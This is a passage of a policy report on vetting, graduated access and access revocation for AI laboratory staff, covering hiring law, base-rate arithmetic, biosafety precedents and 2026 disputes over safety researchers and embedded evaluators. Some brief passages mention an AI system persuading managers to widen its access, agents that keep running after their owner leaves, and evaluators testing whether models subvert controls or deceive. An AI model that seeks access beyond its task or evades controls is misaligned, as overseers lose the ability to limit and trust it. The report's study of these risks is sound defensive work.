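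Other laws restrict particular questions. California generally forbids employers to use credit reports in hiring, but its exceptions include jobs with access to trade secrets, so a laboratory could probably check the finances of researchers who work on secret methods but not of everyone it hires. Most employers in the state must also wait until after a conditional offer to ask about criminal convictions. Federal disability law requires the same wait for medical questions, including mental health questions like those on the government's SF-86 form. In the European Union, data protection law would make a questionnaire copied from that form even harder to justify.

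Employers that apply export rules too broadly can break discrimination law. American law forbids most employers to reject people because of their national origin, and protects citizens, refugees, people with asylum and many permanent residents from rejection because of their citizenship status. In 2023, General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle the Justice Department's claims that its export-control checks had discriminated against non-citizens. The department sued SpaceX the same year for allegedly turning away refugees and people with asylum on export grounds, but dropped the case in 2025. It is safer to hire on merit first and have different staff decide separately whether the job needs an export licence.

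Applicants can refuse to answer, but they may not be hired if they do. Anthropic's privacy notice for people in the United States says that providing some information is voluntary, but that the company may be unable to employ someone who withholds information it needs. Consent is not very free under those conditions, which is another reason to ask for sensitive details only when a role requires them.

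### Applicants who do not exist

Before its stock market listing in November 2026, Anthropic warned investors that it had been a target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected more of them. In the filing, which Constantin quotes, the company also said that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure staff after they join. Anthropic did not say how many false applicants there were or who sent them. Companies have a legal incentive to list every conceivable risk in such filings, but Anthropic reported the false applications as something that had already happened.

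A case outside AI shows how such an applicant can pass an ordinary check. In July 2024, KnowBe4, an American company that trains other firms' staff in computer security, disclosed that it had hired a North Korean as a software engineer. He had used a stolen American identity and a photograph altered with AI. KnowBe4 interviewed him four times by video. The background check found nothing wrong because the identity belonged to a real person with a clean record. He began loading malware as soon as his work laptop arrived. The company's monitoring software detected this, and its security team cut the laptop off the same day.

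KnowBe4 said the impostor had done little damage, partly because it restricts what new employees can access when they start. This is about as close as the public record comes to a test of graduated access. The checks failed and the early limits helped, but he gave himself away so quickly that the limits were barely tested. An impostor who did honest work for six months first would have been much harder to contain.

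The background check failed because it investigated the name the applicant gave without confirming that the applicant was that person. Meeting applicants face to face, comparing them with their identity documents and handing over the laptop in person would solve most of this problem. An established researcher is also harder to impersonate than a remote programmer, because former colleagues would recognise an impostor at conferences. Interns and contractors have thinner public records, so they should get at least as careful an identity check as permanent staff.

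### Pathogens and nuclear material

Some biologists and nuclear workers already undergo compulsory vetting. In the United States, anyone who wants access to the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, which the law calls select agents, must first pass an FBI security risk assessment. The FBI takes fingerprints and searches its databases for a fixed set of disqualifying facts, including a conviction for a serious crime, unlawful drug use, a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces and, for people without permanent residence, citizenship of a country the US designates as a sponsor of terrorism. For the agents of greatest concern, such as the Ebola virus, the employer must also judge the person's suitability before granting access.

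Nuclear power stations run broader checks. Before letting someone enter protected areas unescorted, the operator must verify the person's identity and work history, examine their credit and criminal records, speak to references, and arrange a psychological assessment and a drug and alcohol test. The Energy Department goes further with people who handle nuclear weapons or large amounts of weapons material. They need a security clearance and, every year, medical and psychological evaluations and a review by their supervisor.

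Congress gave these systems access to the FBI's fingerprint records, which a private employer such as an AI company generally can't search without a law that authorises it. The systems also protect physical materials, such as vials of anthrax, which an inspector can count. These materials are harder to copy than an AI company's files, because producing more anthrax takes a laboratory and some skill.

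The pathogen rules suggest a way to run the early stages of graduated access. Regulators exclude certain weakened strains from the controls, including the Sterne strain of anthrax, which vets use in livestock vaccines. A microbiologist whose FBI check is unfinished can therefore learn the techniques on a strain that is unlikely to hurt anyone. An AI laboratory could similarly give a newcomer real experiments on small models trained on harmless data while an investigator finishes the deeper checks.

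Neither field has solved the problem of trusted, long-serving staff who turn out to be dangerous. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 came from Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked at the army's biodefence laboratory for about two decades. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and some scientists still doubt the FBI's conclusion. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts who later studied his medical records found that his history should have disqualified him from access and that the army could have learned of it, but nobody with the power to act on that information had read it.

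### Two in a thousand

Even a good screen flags mostly innocent people when very few applicants mean harm. Suppose that 1,000 people apply, two of whom mean harm, and that the screen catches 70% of those who mean harm and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. On average, it will flag 1.4 of the two who mean harm and about 50 of the 998 who don't, so a flagged applicant is about 97% likely to be innocent.

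Catching more of the people who mean harm does little to make a flag more reliable. If the screen caught 90% of them instead of 70%, the chance that a flagged person meant harm would rise only from 2.7% to 3.5%. If it still caught 70% but wrongly flagged 1% of innocent people instead of 5%, that chance would rise to 12%. An employer choosing between two screening firms should therefore first ask how often each one flags innocent people, though the firms may well not know.

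The National Research Council did a similar calculation for lie detectors in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). It imagined 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies, and a polygraph more accurate than the evidence suggested. If the test were set to catch eight of the ten spies, 1,598 innocent employees would also fail, about 200 for every spy caught. If it were set to fail very few innocent employees, only 39 of them would fail, but eight spies would pass. The council judged the polygraph too inaccurate to justify relying on it to screen staff in federal agencies. US federal law also forbids most private employers from using one on job applicants.

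Before the screen, one applicant in 500 meant harm. Among the 949 who pass, the figure is about one in 1,600, so a company that rejected everyone flagged would cut the risk by more than two-thirds. Whether this justifies rejecting 50 innocent people depends on when the screen happens. A famous laboratory already rejects most applicants for other reasons, so 50 more rejections would make little difference. But deep checks come after the offer, when each false alarm means losing someone the company has already chosen.

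False alarms also affect some groups more than others. If half of the 1,000 applicants have close foreign ties and the screen relies on those ties, nearly all of the 50 innocent people flagged will come from that half. About 10% of the innocent applicants with close foreign ties will then be falsely flagged, compared with almost none of the others.

A second check can narrow the list. If all 51 people had an interview as accurate as the first screen, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first screen's, about one person who meant harm and two or three innocent people would remain. The company would have missed half of those who meant harm, since each could be missed at either stage. In practice, the mistakes would overlap. A trained agent prepares for both the form and the interview, and an innocent person with a complicated family history may look suspicious in both.

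Graduated access makes weak evidence easier to use, because the employer can start a flagged person on less sensitive work until an investigator resolves the question. This treats 50 innocent people better than rejecting them would, but it still delays their careers. If the delays fall mainly on one nationality, they may also be unlawful.

Defenders of vetting reply that the calculation omits people whom vetting deters from applying. A spy who expects an investigator to call former colleagues may choose an easier target. The National Research Council accepted that polygraphs might deter some people and lead others to confess, even if the tests were poor at detecting deception. Such deterrence depends on applicants believing that the checks work, which is one reason employers say so little about them.

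Defenders of vetting have a better argument when it comes to false identities. The 5% error rate applies to judging motives from indirect signs. Identity checks produce far fewer false alarms, and a second document or a phone call settles most of them. Impostors may also be more common than spies who apply under their own names, though nobody has published a count. An employer with a small budget should therefore check everyone's identity and work history, and investigate motives only for the few people who will handle frontier weights.

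### The careless and the conscientious

A researcher with a clean criminal record and modest debts can still launch the wrong compute job by mistake. SEAD-4, the US government's guidelines for judging security clearances, does cover past mishandling of protected information and misuse of computer systems. A record of such conduct is the most relevant evidence an employer could get, but previous employers are often unwilling to share it, and someone who has just finished a doctorate may never have handled anything sensitive.

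Psychological tests predict misconduct a little better than chance. Van Iddekinge and colleagues (2012) combined many studies of integrity tests, questionnaires that employers use to predict theft, rule-breaking and similar conduct. The tests' correlation with misconduct at work was about 0.3, where 1 would be perfect prediction. It was roughly half that when misconduct was measured from other people's reports or the employer's records instead of employees' own accounts. A correlation of 0.15 accounts for about 2% of the differences in misconduct between people. Few of the workers in such studies had jobs similar to training AI models.

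A safety researcher who would run an unapproved test to expose a danger would probably pass every check described here. An employer could try to find such people by asking about past disputes with management, but the answers would also identify people who object through the proper channels. A company that stopped hiring this second group would lose the staff most likely to warn it about a dangerous experiment.

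## How access is extended, reviewed and withdrawn

Background checks show little about how carefully someone will run an experiment, so an organisation has to base most promotions on what colleagues have seen the person do. No AI laboratory has published criteria for such promotions, so the criteria below are a proposal that borrows from personnel security and high-containment biology.

### What earns the next stage

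Promotion to a higher level of access could depend on time served, completed supervised work, a sponsor's recommendation and a security decision. Time served is the easiest of these to measure but the weakest evidence, because a researcher who causes no trouble for six months may be careful or just have had little to do. It makes sense only as a minimum requirement, to give supervisors enough chances to watch the person work.

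Supervised work is better evidence if the organisation specifies exactly what the researcher must do. A newcomer can aim for "five experiments taken from written request to deletion of the models, with logs that match the requests", and a reviewer can check whether it was done. "Shows good judgement" is too vague for either purpose. Ideally, at least one of the five experiments goes wrong, so that supervisors can see how quickly the researcher admits it.

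*I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) applies the methods of personnel security to AI systems that might betray their users' trust. It starts from a model in which a trustworthy person has benign intentions, integrity, competence and consistency. Five well-run experiments are good evidence of competence and fair evidence of consistency, but little evidence of benign intentions, since a patient spy would complete them too. A sponsor, a senior colleague who has worked closely with the newcomer, can say more about integrity, such as whether the person follows a tedious rule when nobody is checking. Sponsors tend to like the people they have taught, so the highest stage of access should also require a second opinion from another team.

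The security decision covers whether the vetting for the next stage is complete and whether the job needs the extra access. A researcher who has met every other condition but works only on small models doesn't need frontier weights. Some researchers will ask for them anyway if colleagues treat the stages as ranks, so pay and job titles should not depend on the stage.

| Promotion to | Evidence from the work | Who must agree |
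|---|---|---|
| Small supervised compute | Two experiment plans that a reviewer has accepted | Sponsor and security officer |
| Independent compute under a quota | Five supervised experiments with matching logs | The same two, and a researcher from another team |
| Frontier weights and large runs | Six months within the quota, and practice runs beside an experienced colleague | The same three, and a research head outside the person's reporting line |

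The numbers in the table are starting points, and an organisation should change them if they let careless people through or hold careful ones back.

### Why the manager should not decide alone

A line manager knows the researcher's work best and should explain why the project needs the access. But the manager bears the cost of a delay and only a small part of the cost of a disaster. Suppose waiting another month costs the team $50,000 in lost work, and granting the access now adds a 1-in-2,000 chance of a $200 million loss to the company. The expected loss from granting it now is $100,000, so the company should wait, but a manager who answers only for the team's results would go ahead. The OpenAI executives who put the release schedule ahead of better monitoring faced the same kind of pressure.

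Managers can also be too slow. A manager who dislikes a researcher, or wants to keep a useful assistant, can never request the promotion. Researchers should therefore be able to apply for promotion themselves, and whoever decides should have to answer within perhaps two weeks and explain any refusal in writing.

Martin and Mercer warn that an AI system might persuade a manager to expand its access by claiming that it can't do its tasks otherwise. People make the same argument, and it works because it is often true. The manager should have to name the task and the specific permission it requires, so that security staff can check whether a narrower permission would be enough.

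### Training for the most dangerous viruses

Laboratories at biosafety level 4, the highest level, have much more experience than AI research organisations of promoting people in stages. They study viruses such as Ebola, so a newcomer's mistake could kill the newcomer or a colleague. In many of them, staff wear full-body suits with a separate air supply and leave through a chemical shower.

In 2008, Le Duc, Anderson, Bloom and colleagues published a training framework that the directors of most such laboratories in North America had agreed on. Trainees learn the theory of containment, then practise the techniques by hand, then do the real job beside a mentor. This is another precedent for starting researchers on theory, although here the theory prepares them for specific practical work and does not replace it.

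American federal rules require people to be trained before they enter an area where the most dangerous pathogens are handled or stored, and to take a refresher every year. The record must include the trainee's name, the date, a description of the training and the means used to confirm that the trainee understood it. The rules do not set a number of supervised hours, so laboratories set their own. If a laboratory required 100 hours, a trainee doing three three-hour sessions a week would need about 11 weeks. Usually, the mentor signs off individual procedures, and biosafety staff and the laboratory's leadership approve independent work. Federal approval to handle these pathogens lasts at most three years, and a designated official at the institution must tell the government immediately when the institution ends someone's access, and why.

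An AI laboratory could copy the separate sign-offs and the expiry date, but a required number of supervised hours would work less well. A mentor in a suit laboratory can see whether a trainee handles a needle correctly, but a mentor in an AI laboratory can sit next to a trainee for 100 hours while a training job runs and learn little about the trainee's judgement. It is better to count completed experiments in AI research, though a supervisor should still watch the first few from start to finish.

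### Access before the checks are finished

Provisional access lets a person start some work while an investigator finishes the vetting. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, part of the SL5 draft, requires compensating controls for this access, meaning extra safeguards that make up for the missing checks. For a researcher waiting for clearance to use more compute, these could include a colleague's approval for every job and a daily review of the logs.

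Provisional access can easily become permanent when the investigator is late, the researcher is doing well, and nobody wants to interrupt the project. An automatic expiry date forces someone to decide whether to extend it. If the check is still incomplete by then, the organisation can extend the same limited access, but it should not give the researcher more access because nothing has gone wrong so far.

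The American government grants interim clearances on a similar basis and can withdraw them without the appeal that normally follows the loss of a full clearance. A private laboratory that withdraws access should at least tell the researcher whether the reason is an adverse finding or a delay in the investigation. Otherwise the researcher and their colleagues will probably assume there was an adverse finding.

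### Why trust needs another look

Martin and Mercer divide protective measures into three groups. Pre-trust measures, such as vetting, come before the organisation gives someone access, and in-trust measures, such as monitoring and support for staff, come afterwards. The third group, governance and workplace culture, supports both. An organisation that spends most of its effort on pre-trust measures will miss most of the problem, because most known harmful insiders turned after joining rather than arriving with hostile plans.

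Infiltrators may be more common among undetected cases, since a trained infiltrator is presumably harder to catch than an angry employee. Martin and Mercer point out that organisations underestimate covert activity, and that much of personnel security has little empirical evidence behind it. Even so, no interview can predict how a person's life will change. A researcher may run up debts, fall out with a manager or be approached by a foreign government years after passing every check.

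The SL5 Task Force's draft would repeat the screening every 18 months for staff at the lowest sensitivity level and every 13 months for those at the highest. For 1,000 people, that means about 670 screenings a year at the slower rate and 920 at the faster one. If a serious change is equally likely at any time, the next screening comes on average nine months later at the lowest level and six and a half months later at the highest. The faster schedule shortens the average delay by only two and a half months, and a spy could still do plenty of damage before the next screening.

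The draft partly makes up for this by requiring a new screening when a person moves to a more sensitive role or when continuous monitoring detects a trigger event. It also allows for a formal partnership with the government, under which the government's rules on reinvestigation would apply.

### Watching for changes in behaviour

Monitoring software compares what people do with what they normally do, or with what their job requires. At an AI laboratory, it could flag a researcher who copied an unusual amount of source code or submitted jobs under a colleague's project code. Martin and Mercer mention user behaviour analytics tools, which look for unusual patterns, and data loss prevention tools, which look for sensitive material leaving the organisation.

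Tools that flag unusual behaviour produce many false alarms because researchers often behave unusually. If a system wrongly flagged one researcher in 1,000 each working day, a laboratory with 1,000 researchers would get about 250 false alarms a year, which two analysts could handle. If it wrongly flagged one in 50, there would be 5,000, and the analysts would soon start closing them unread. It is also unclear how many real threats the software would catch, since Martin and Mercer report that practitioners still struggle to find reliable early signs that a person is becoming a risk.

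Colleagues may notice things that software can't detect, such as a researcher becoming bitter or suddenly secretive. They need a confidential way to raise concerns, and some assurance that the researcher will be talked to rather than fired. Many worrying changes have innocent causes, like a divorce or a sick child, and an employer that offers help may also remove a motive for harm.

Monitoring data, like the chat logs in the theory-only stage, should stay with the security team, or researchers will move their conversations to private phones.

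### Taking access away

Employees tend to accumulate permissions as they change jobs because nobody cancels the old ones, a problem security specialists call privilege creep. After three moves, a researcher might hold the permissions for four jobs, including combinations that no single job needs and that let one person bypass two-person approval. An organisation should therefore set permissions from scratch for each new role. If a researcher has to hand over unfinished work, it is reasonable to leave the old access in place for a short time, provided it expires automatically.

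When someone leaves, the list is longer than an email account and a badge. It includes:

- keys and passwords that programs use to reach data or models
- jobs still waiting in the scheduler's queue
- AI agents that run under the person's account
- shared mailboxes and rented cloud machines
- copies of data or models on a laptop

Agents are easy to forget because they keep running after their owner leaves the organisation. Each one should have a named human owner and should stop when that person leaves, unless someone else takes it over.

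Automatic expiry is the best safeguard against forgotten access. Permissions that lapse every 90 days unless somebody renews them will occasionally interrupt legitimate work, but without an expiry date, access may continue for years before somebody remembers to cancel it.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An organisation that can withdraw access quickly can also use that power against critics. A dispute at OpenAI in autumn 2026 shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell whether this has happened. Around the start of October, the company dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on safety. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, in its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation.

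OpenAI wrote of the AI safety researchers it fired that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. In a statement that ABC News carried, the company added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI alleged a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or to Hugging Face.

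Korbak gave a different account. He said OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said the three had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to three of the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking to the press or dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Balesni had been working with people at other companies on ensuring that AI models can still be monitored. They said he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and kept his managers informed. They had also heard rumours that someone had shared a board-level memo, but nobody had put that accusation to them.

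Wang still had access to an executive's mailbox that OpenAI had given her for recruiting. The letter states that she asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it, that the department failed to do so, and that her inbox and the executive's appeared as one. She opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes. OpenAI has not published its version, but if the letter is right, an expiry date on the mailbox permission would have prevented the episode.

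The public evidence is too thin to establish who is right. The three researchers have an obvious interest in describing their own conduct favourably, and an employer can have legitimate reasons for keeping an investigation private. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the researchers say the company was still developing the relevant ones during an unprecedented investigation. A dated copy of the rules that applied to Korbak's contact with METR would largely resolve this disagreement.

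OpenAI has had a similar dispute before. In 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said the supposed leak was a document on safety planning, which he had checked for sensitive details and sent to three outside researchers for comment. He also said he had received a warning for sending the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI denied that the concerns he had raised led to his departure. In both disputes, safety staff thought they were allowed to consult outsiders and the company disagreed, though two cases don't prove a pattern of retaliation.

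### Protecting people who object

Dismissing a critic attracts attention, but a company could silence one more quietly by moving them to a lower access stage, cutting their compute quota or letting a permission lapse, and it could describe any of these as routine security. A graduated system creates more opportunities to do this than one that gives everyone the same access.

The first step is to write criteria for losing access that are as specific as those for gaining it. "Copied restricted code to a personal device" is specific enough to use, whereas "loss of trust" can cover anything. Korbak and colleagues similarly urged OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

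Security staff must be able to cut off a suspected thief within minutes, so an appeal has to come afterwards. The organisation could suspend the person's access but keep them on full pay, give them the allegation in writing within five working days, and let them answer it. The appeal should then go to someone who took no part in the suspension and doesn't report to any executive the person has criticised. The security team may have to withhold a source's name or a detection method, but it can nearly always say which file or conversation the case is about.

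Reviewers could also check whether people who raise concerns lose access unusually often. Suppose 5% of researchers move down a stage in a normal year, and two of the ten who filed a complaint moved down. If complaints had no effect, two or more of the ten would still move down about 9% of the time, so this result would be a reason to read the ten files but would not prove retaliation.

A reporting channel protects staff only if their complaints go to someone other than the managers concerned. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* covers a 2024 letter in which current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for an anonymous way to raise safety concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to give staff who work on the most serious risks an anonymous internal channel and monthly updates on any reports they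 make.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 allows a person to disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of the law. This protection doesn't cover disclosure to an outside evaluator such as METR, so a worried researcher needs the employer's permission to share trade secrets with one.

### Outsiders with staff access

In October and November 2026, two laboratories gave outside evaluators some of the access that staff have, on terms agreed beforehand. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto METR's conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants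 s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year, so it had a record of handling the company's confidential material before its access grew. This resembles graduated access much more closely than anything a laboratory has published about its own recruits, although Anthropic did not describe it that way. Anthropic also asks that evaluators hold no equity in the company, which it could hardly ask of employees.

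METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared three weeks later. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. Readers still can't check the reasoning, but they know where the gaps are. An employee who signs an ordinary non-disclosure agreement usually can't tell the public where the gaps are.

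OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, sets out a narrower arrangement covering four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. The protocols also cover disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at the company, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will study whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors during training, testing and internal use, and may publicly explain the limits of their work. Transluce's pilot, described in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, lasts six weeks and covers only the company's internal tests of whether its models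 deceive, manipulate or cheat.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but agreed that the pilot falls short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI did not end its work with METR, as the dismissed researchers had feared it might, but their fear that it would give outside auditors much less access looks at least partly right.

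A narrow scope follows the rule of least privilege and is well justified when METR has people inside two rival companies. But nobody knows beforehand where problems will arise. Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. An evaluator confined to one set of tests for six weeks could miss a similar problem. A sensible compromise would let evaluators request a wider scope during their stay, require the company to answer promptly, and allow evaluators to publish that they were refused.

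## The cost to recruitment

A researcher with offers from several laboratories can choose one that gives new staff compute on the first day. Nobody has published a study of a theory-only stage, so we don't know how many candidates would turn down a job that began with one. The evidence is indirect and comes mainly from what employers offer and the reasons researchers give for joining or leaving.

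### Compute as part of the offer

In July 2025, while Meta was recruiting for its Superintelligence Lab, Mark Zuckerberg told The Information that recruits to other parts of the company used to ask how large their role would be. He said AI researchers instead wanted "the least number of people reporting to me and the most GPUs" (quoted in Windows Central). He also argued that giving each researcher more compute than rivals did would help Meta recruit "the best people" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Zuckerberg had a reason to talk about chips, because the press was reporting widely on Meta's signing bonuses, which he said were largely exaggerated.

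Researchers themselves have ranked compute much lower. *Career Preferences of AI Talent* (Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot, 2020) surveyed 254 people who had recently finished AI doctorates at leading American universities. Between 64% and 70% rated growth opportunities, professional culture, technical challenges and control over their own research as extremely important in a job. Access to compute and data came near the bottom, although most respondents gave it some weight. The survey closed in January 2020, almost three years before ChatGPT, and only 11% of the people invited took part. CSET, the Georgetown University centre where Aiken and colleagues worked, also surveyed more than 400 AI researchers, and they named talent more often than compute as what limited their projects.

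Researchers who care little about the size of a cluster may still object to having no access to one. Most AI research questions need at least some computing, so a theory-only stage would also take away the control over research that respondents ranked near the top.

Compute has become scarcer since the 2020 survey, and more recent accounts treat it as more important. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) lists four things that top researchers weigh: compute, money, the company's chances of leading the field, and whether they trust its leaders with that much power.

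### People who left over compute

Several researchers have said publicly that they left Google partly because of compute. The Star's *Google's own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026), a Bloomberg story, describes how Andrew Dai found that Google's Gemini model could not tell from a photograph who was winning a board game. Dai wanted to work on the problem, decided he would never get enough compute for it inside Google, and left to found a start-up. Google offered another researcher, Anna Goldie, more compute to stay, but she left and said her new company had found about as much elsewhere. Google replied that it has a rigorous process for giving compute to its top priorities.

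The best-known case is Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer. *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley* (Clark, Woo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring him back. Less than two years later, he told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project, and soon afterwards he left for OpenAI. The timing suggests that the cut influenced his decision, but he may have had other reasons.

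Most departures have several causes. In *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), five current and former employees gave several reasons, including rivals' cash offers, low morale and the chance to own stock in OpenAI or Anthropic before it was publicly traded. When staff left the start-up Thinking Machines in January, Fortune (2026) named compute as a possible factor, but a former OpenAI researcher told the magazine the departures had more to do with money.

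Researchers who move to a rival may still have to compete for chips. At OpenAI, they must apply to top executives for computing "credits" before a project can start, according to a Financial Times investigation that The American Bazaar summarised in February. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* that long-term research still takes up most of the company's compute and includes hundreds of projects that began with researchers' own ideas.

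These people are a poor guide to how an ordinary recruit would react to a wait of one to three months. They were senior, they wanted large amounts of compute for their own ideas, and those who now run start-ups benefit from describing big companies as slow. The closest thing to a test came in 2024, when Google paused some research projects for about a quarter to make room for a large training run. Dai said some people abandoned their work as a result. But the researchers had not agreed to that pause, whereas a recruit would know about a theory-only stage before signing.

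Dai complained mainly about uncertainty. He liked having paid for a year of compute because "No one's going to take it away from you." A laboratory could offer similar certainty by stating in the offer letter when compute starts and promising a quota that managers can't reassign for the first year. Some candidates might prefer that to a rival's offer of compute that starts on the first day but depends on what executives want next month.

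Plentiful compute is also not enough to keep people. Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks researchers through public information, calculated that Meta hired three researchers or advanced engineers in 2025 for each one who left. OpenAI hired 5.7 and Anthropic 22, as Nolan reported. Anthropic says it vets personnel strictly and monitors them for insider risk, so tight security doesn't seem to have prevented it from hiring. Its ratio is probably due in large part to its rapid growth and valuable stock, and may be weak evidence of how well it would hire and keep people if it made newcomers wait for chips.

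DeepMind is a less encouraging precedent. In 2025 it tightened its review of publications and imposed a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers, to stop competitors from using its research. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, said DeepMind's hiring position deteriorated at about the same time. Like a theory-only stage, the embargo replaced something researchers value with security rules. However, Google was also pushing DeepMind's staff towards products and rivals were offering very high pay, so nobody can say how much the embargo contributed.

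### What newcomers get from fellowships

The Anthropic Fellows Program and MATS already give some people with no record at a frontier laboratory a compute budget immediately. The first supports people doing AI safety research, and the second is a nonprofit that pairs fellows with mentors from laboratories and research groups. The last column of the table converts their budgets to chip-hours at the price assumed earlier, $3 per chip-hour. Fellows may spend part of the money on other things, such as access to a company's model.

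| Programme | Compute budget per fellow | Chip-hours a month |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows, May and July 2026 | About $15,000 a month | About 5,000 |
| MATS, summer 2026 | $12,000 for 12 weeks | About 1,450 |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | $8,000 a month | About 2,700 |
| MATS, winter 2027, technical tracks | Up to $16,000 a month | Up to about 5,300 |

The largest fellowship compute budgets are close to the 5,760 chip-hours a month a researcher would get in the third stage of a graduated system. For its winter technical tracks, MATS will spend up to two and a half times as much on a fellow's compute as on the $6,400 monthly stipend. A candidate choosing between a fellowship and a job that starts with a theory-only stage would therefore get more compute as a fellow, at least at first.

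The programmes can be this generous because they keep most of the risk outside the laboratory. Anthropic tells applicants that fellows mainly use external infrastructure, such as open-source models and publicly available paid models. More than 80% of fellows in an earlier cohort produced papers, which would have been much harder without running experiments.

MATS also extends its support in stages. Fellows start with experiments, and after the first 12 weeks they can apply for another six to 12 months. MATS decides based on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's work. About 75% continue.

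A laboratory could copy this for its own recruits by renting them machines with no connection to its own cluster and letting them study public models, either during the theory-only stage or instead of it. That would remove much of the harm to recruitment and give supervisors real experiments to judge. The arrangement would not suit someone hired to work on the company's own models, and the laboratory would still have to keep its secret methods off the rented machines.

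### Whom a wait would turn away

Experimentalists would lose the most. They think by running experiments and would be bad at a job made up of plans and proofs. They may also be the people the laboratory most needs to train better models.

University researchers are harder to predict. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Researchers used to so little compute might tolerate a short wait, but many academics move to industry to escape this shortage. Four GPUs running for 30 days provide 2,880 chip-hours, nearly five times the 600 that the second-stage chemistry project needed. A newcomer from a university could therefore spend months at an industry laboratory with less compute than they had before.

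Candidates with rival offers can refuse most easily, and they are often the ones an employer wants most. Losing one can lead to losing others, since one or two important hires attract more and a prominent departure can prompt further departures, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). Someone who accepts and then resigns during the wait may harm the laboratory more than someone who declines. The same article reports that frequent departures interrupt projects, unsettle colleagues and leave companies paying repeatedly to recruit the same small group.

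People on fixed terms would have the least time to recover from a wait. A three-month wait would be as long as the whole of MATS's main programme, which offers J-1 exchange visas to foreign participants who come to the United States, according to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*. The same wait would take up a quarter of a one-year contract or visa, and the researcher might then have to apply for the next job without an experimental result to show. Even permanent jobs can be short. Andrew Tulloch, whom Meta hired on a package reportedly worth up to $1.5 billion, decided to leave in less than a year, according to Ynetnews' *Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI shaken by billion-dollar pay*.

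A fixed-term researcher should probably skip the theory-only stage and start with small supervised experiments on harmless data. With this exception, a laboratory could avoid its own rule by hiring everyone on short contracts.

### What accepting the wait shows

The stage would attract some people. Mathematicians and other theorists would give up little. A safety researcher might see the rule as evidence that the employer takes its own warnings seriously, and someone from a nuclear or biological laboratory would find it familiar.

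Accepting a job with delayed access to compute is not reliable evidence that a candidate is committed to careful research, though employers may be tempted to treat it that way. In economics, an action is a useful signal of a hidden quality only if people who have the quality give up less by taking it than people who lack the quality. A candidate with no other job offer gives up almost nothing by waiting for compute, whether or not they are committed to careful research.

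Suppose a laboratory makes 100 offers, 50 of them to people strongly committed to careful research. Half of the committed candidates and half of the others have a rival offer. All 50 candidates without a rival offer accept the wait. Among those with one, 15 of the 25 committed candidates accept it, as do five of the other 25. The laboratory then has 70 recruits, of whom 40, or 57%, are committed. The wait has raised the share of committed people by only seven percentage points and driven away 30 of the 50 candidates with rival offers.

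Acceptance is a stronger sign of commitment among the 20 people who turned down a rival offer, of whom 15 (75%) are committed. A manager could reasonably give some weight to that choice, but none to acceptance by someone who had no alternative.

### How long the checks take

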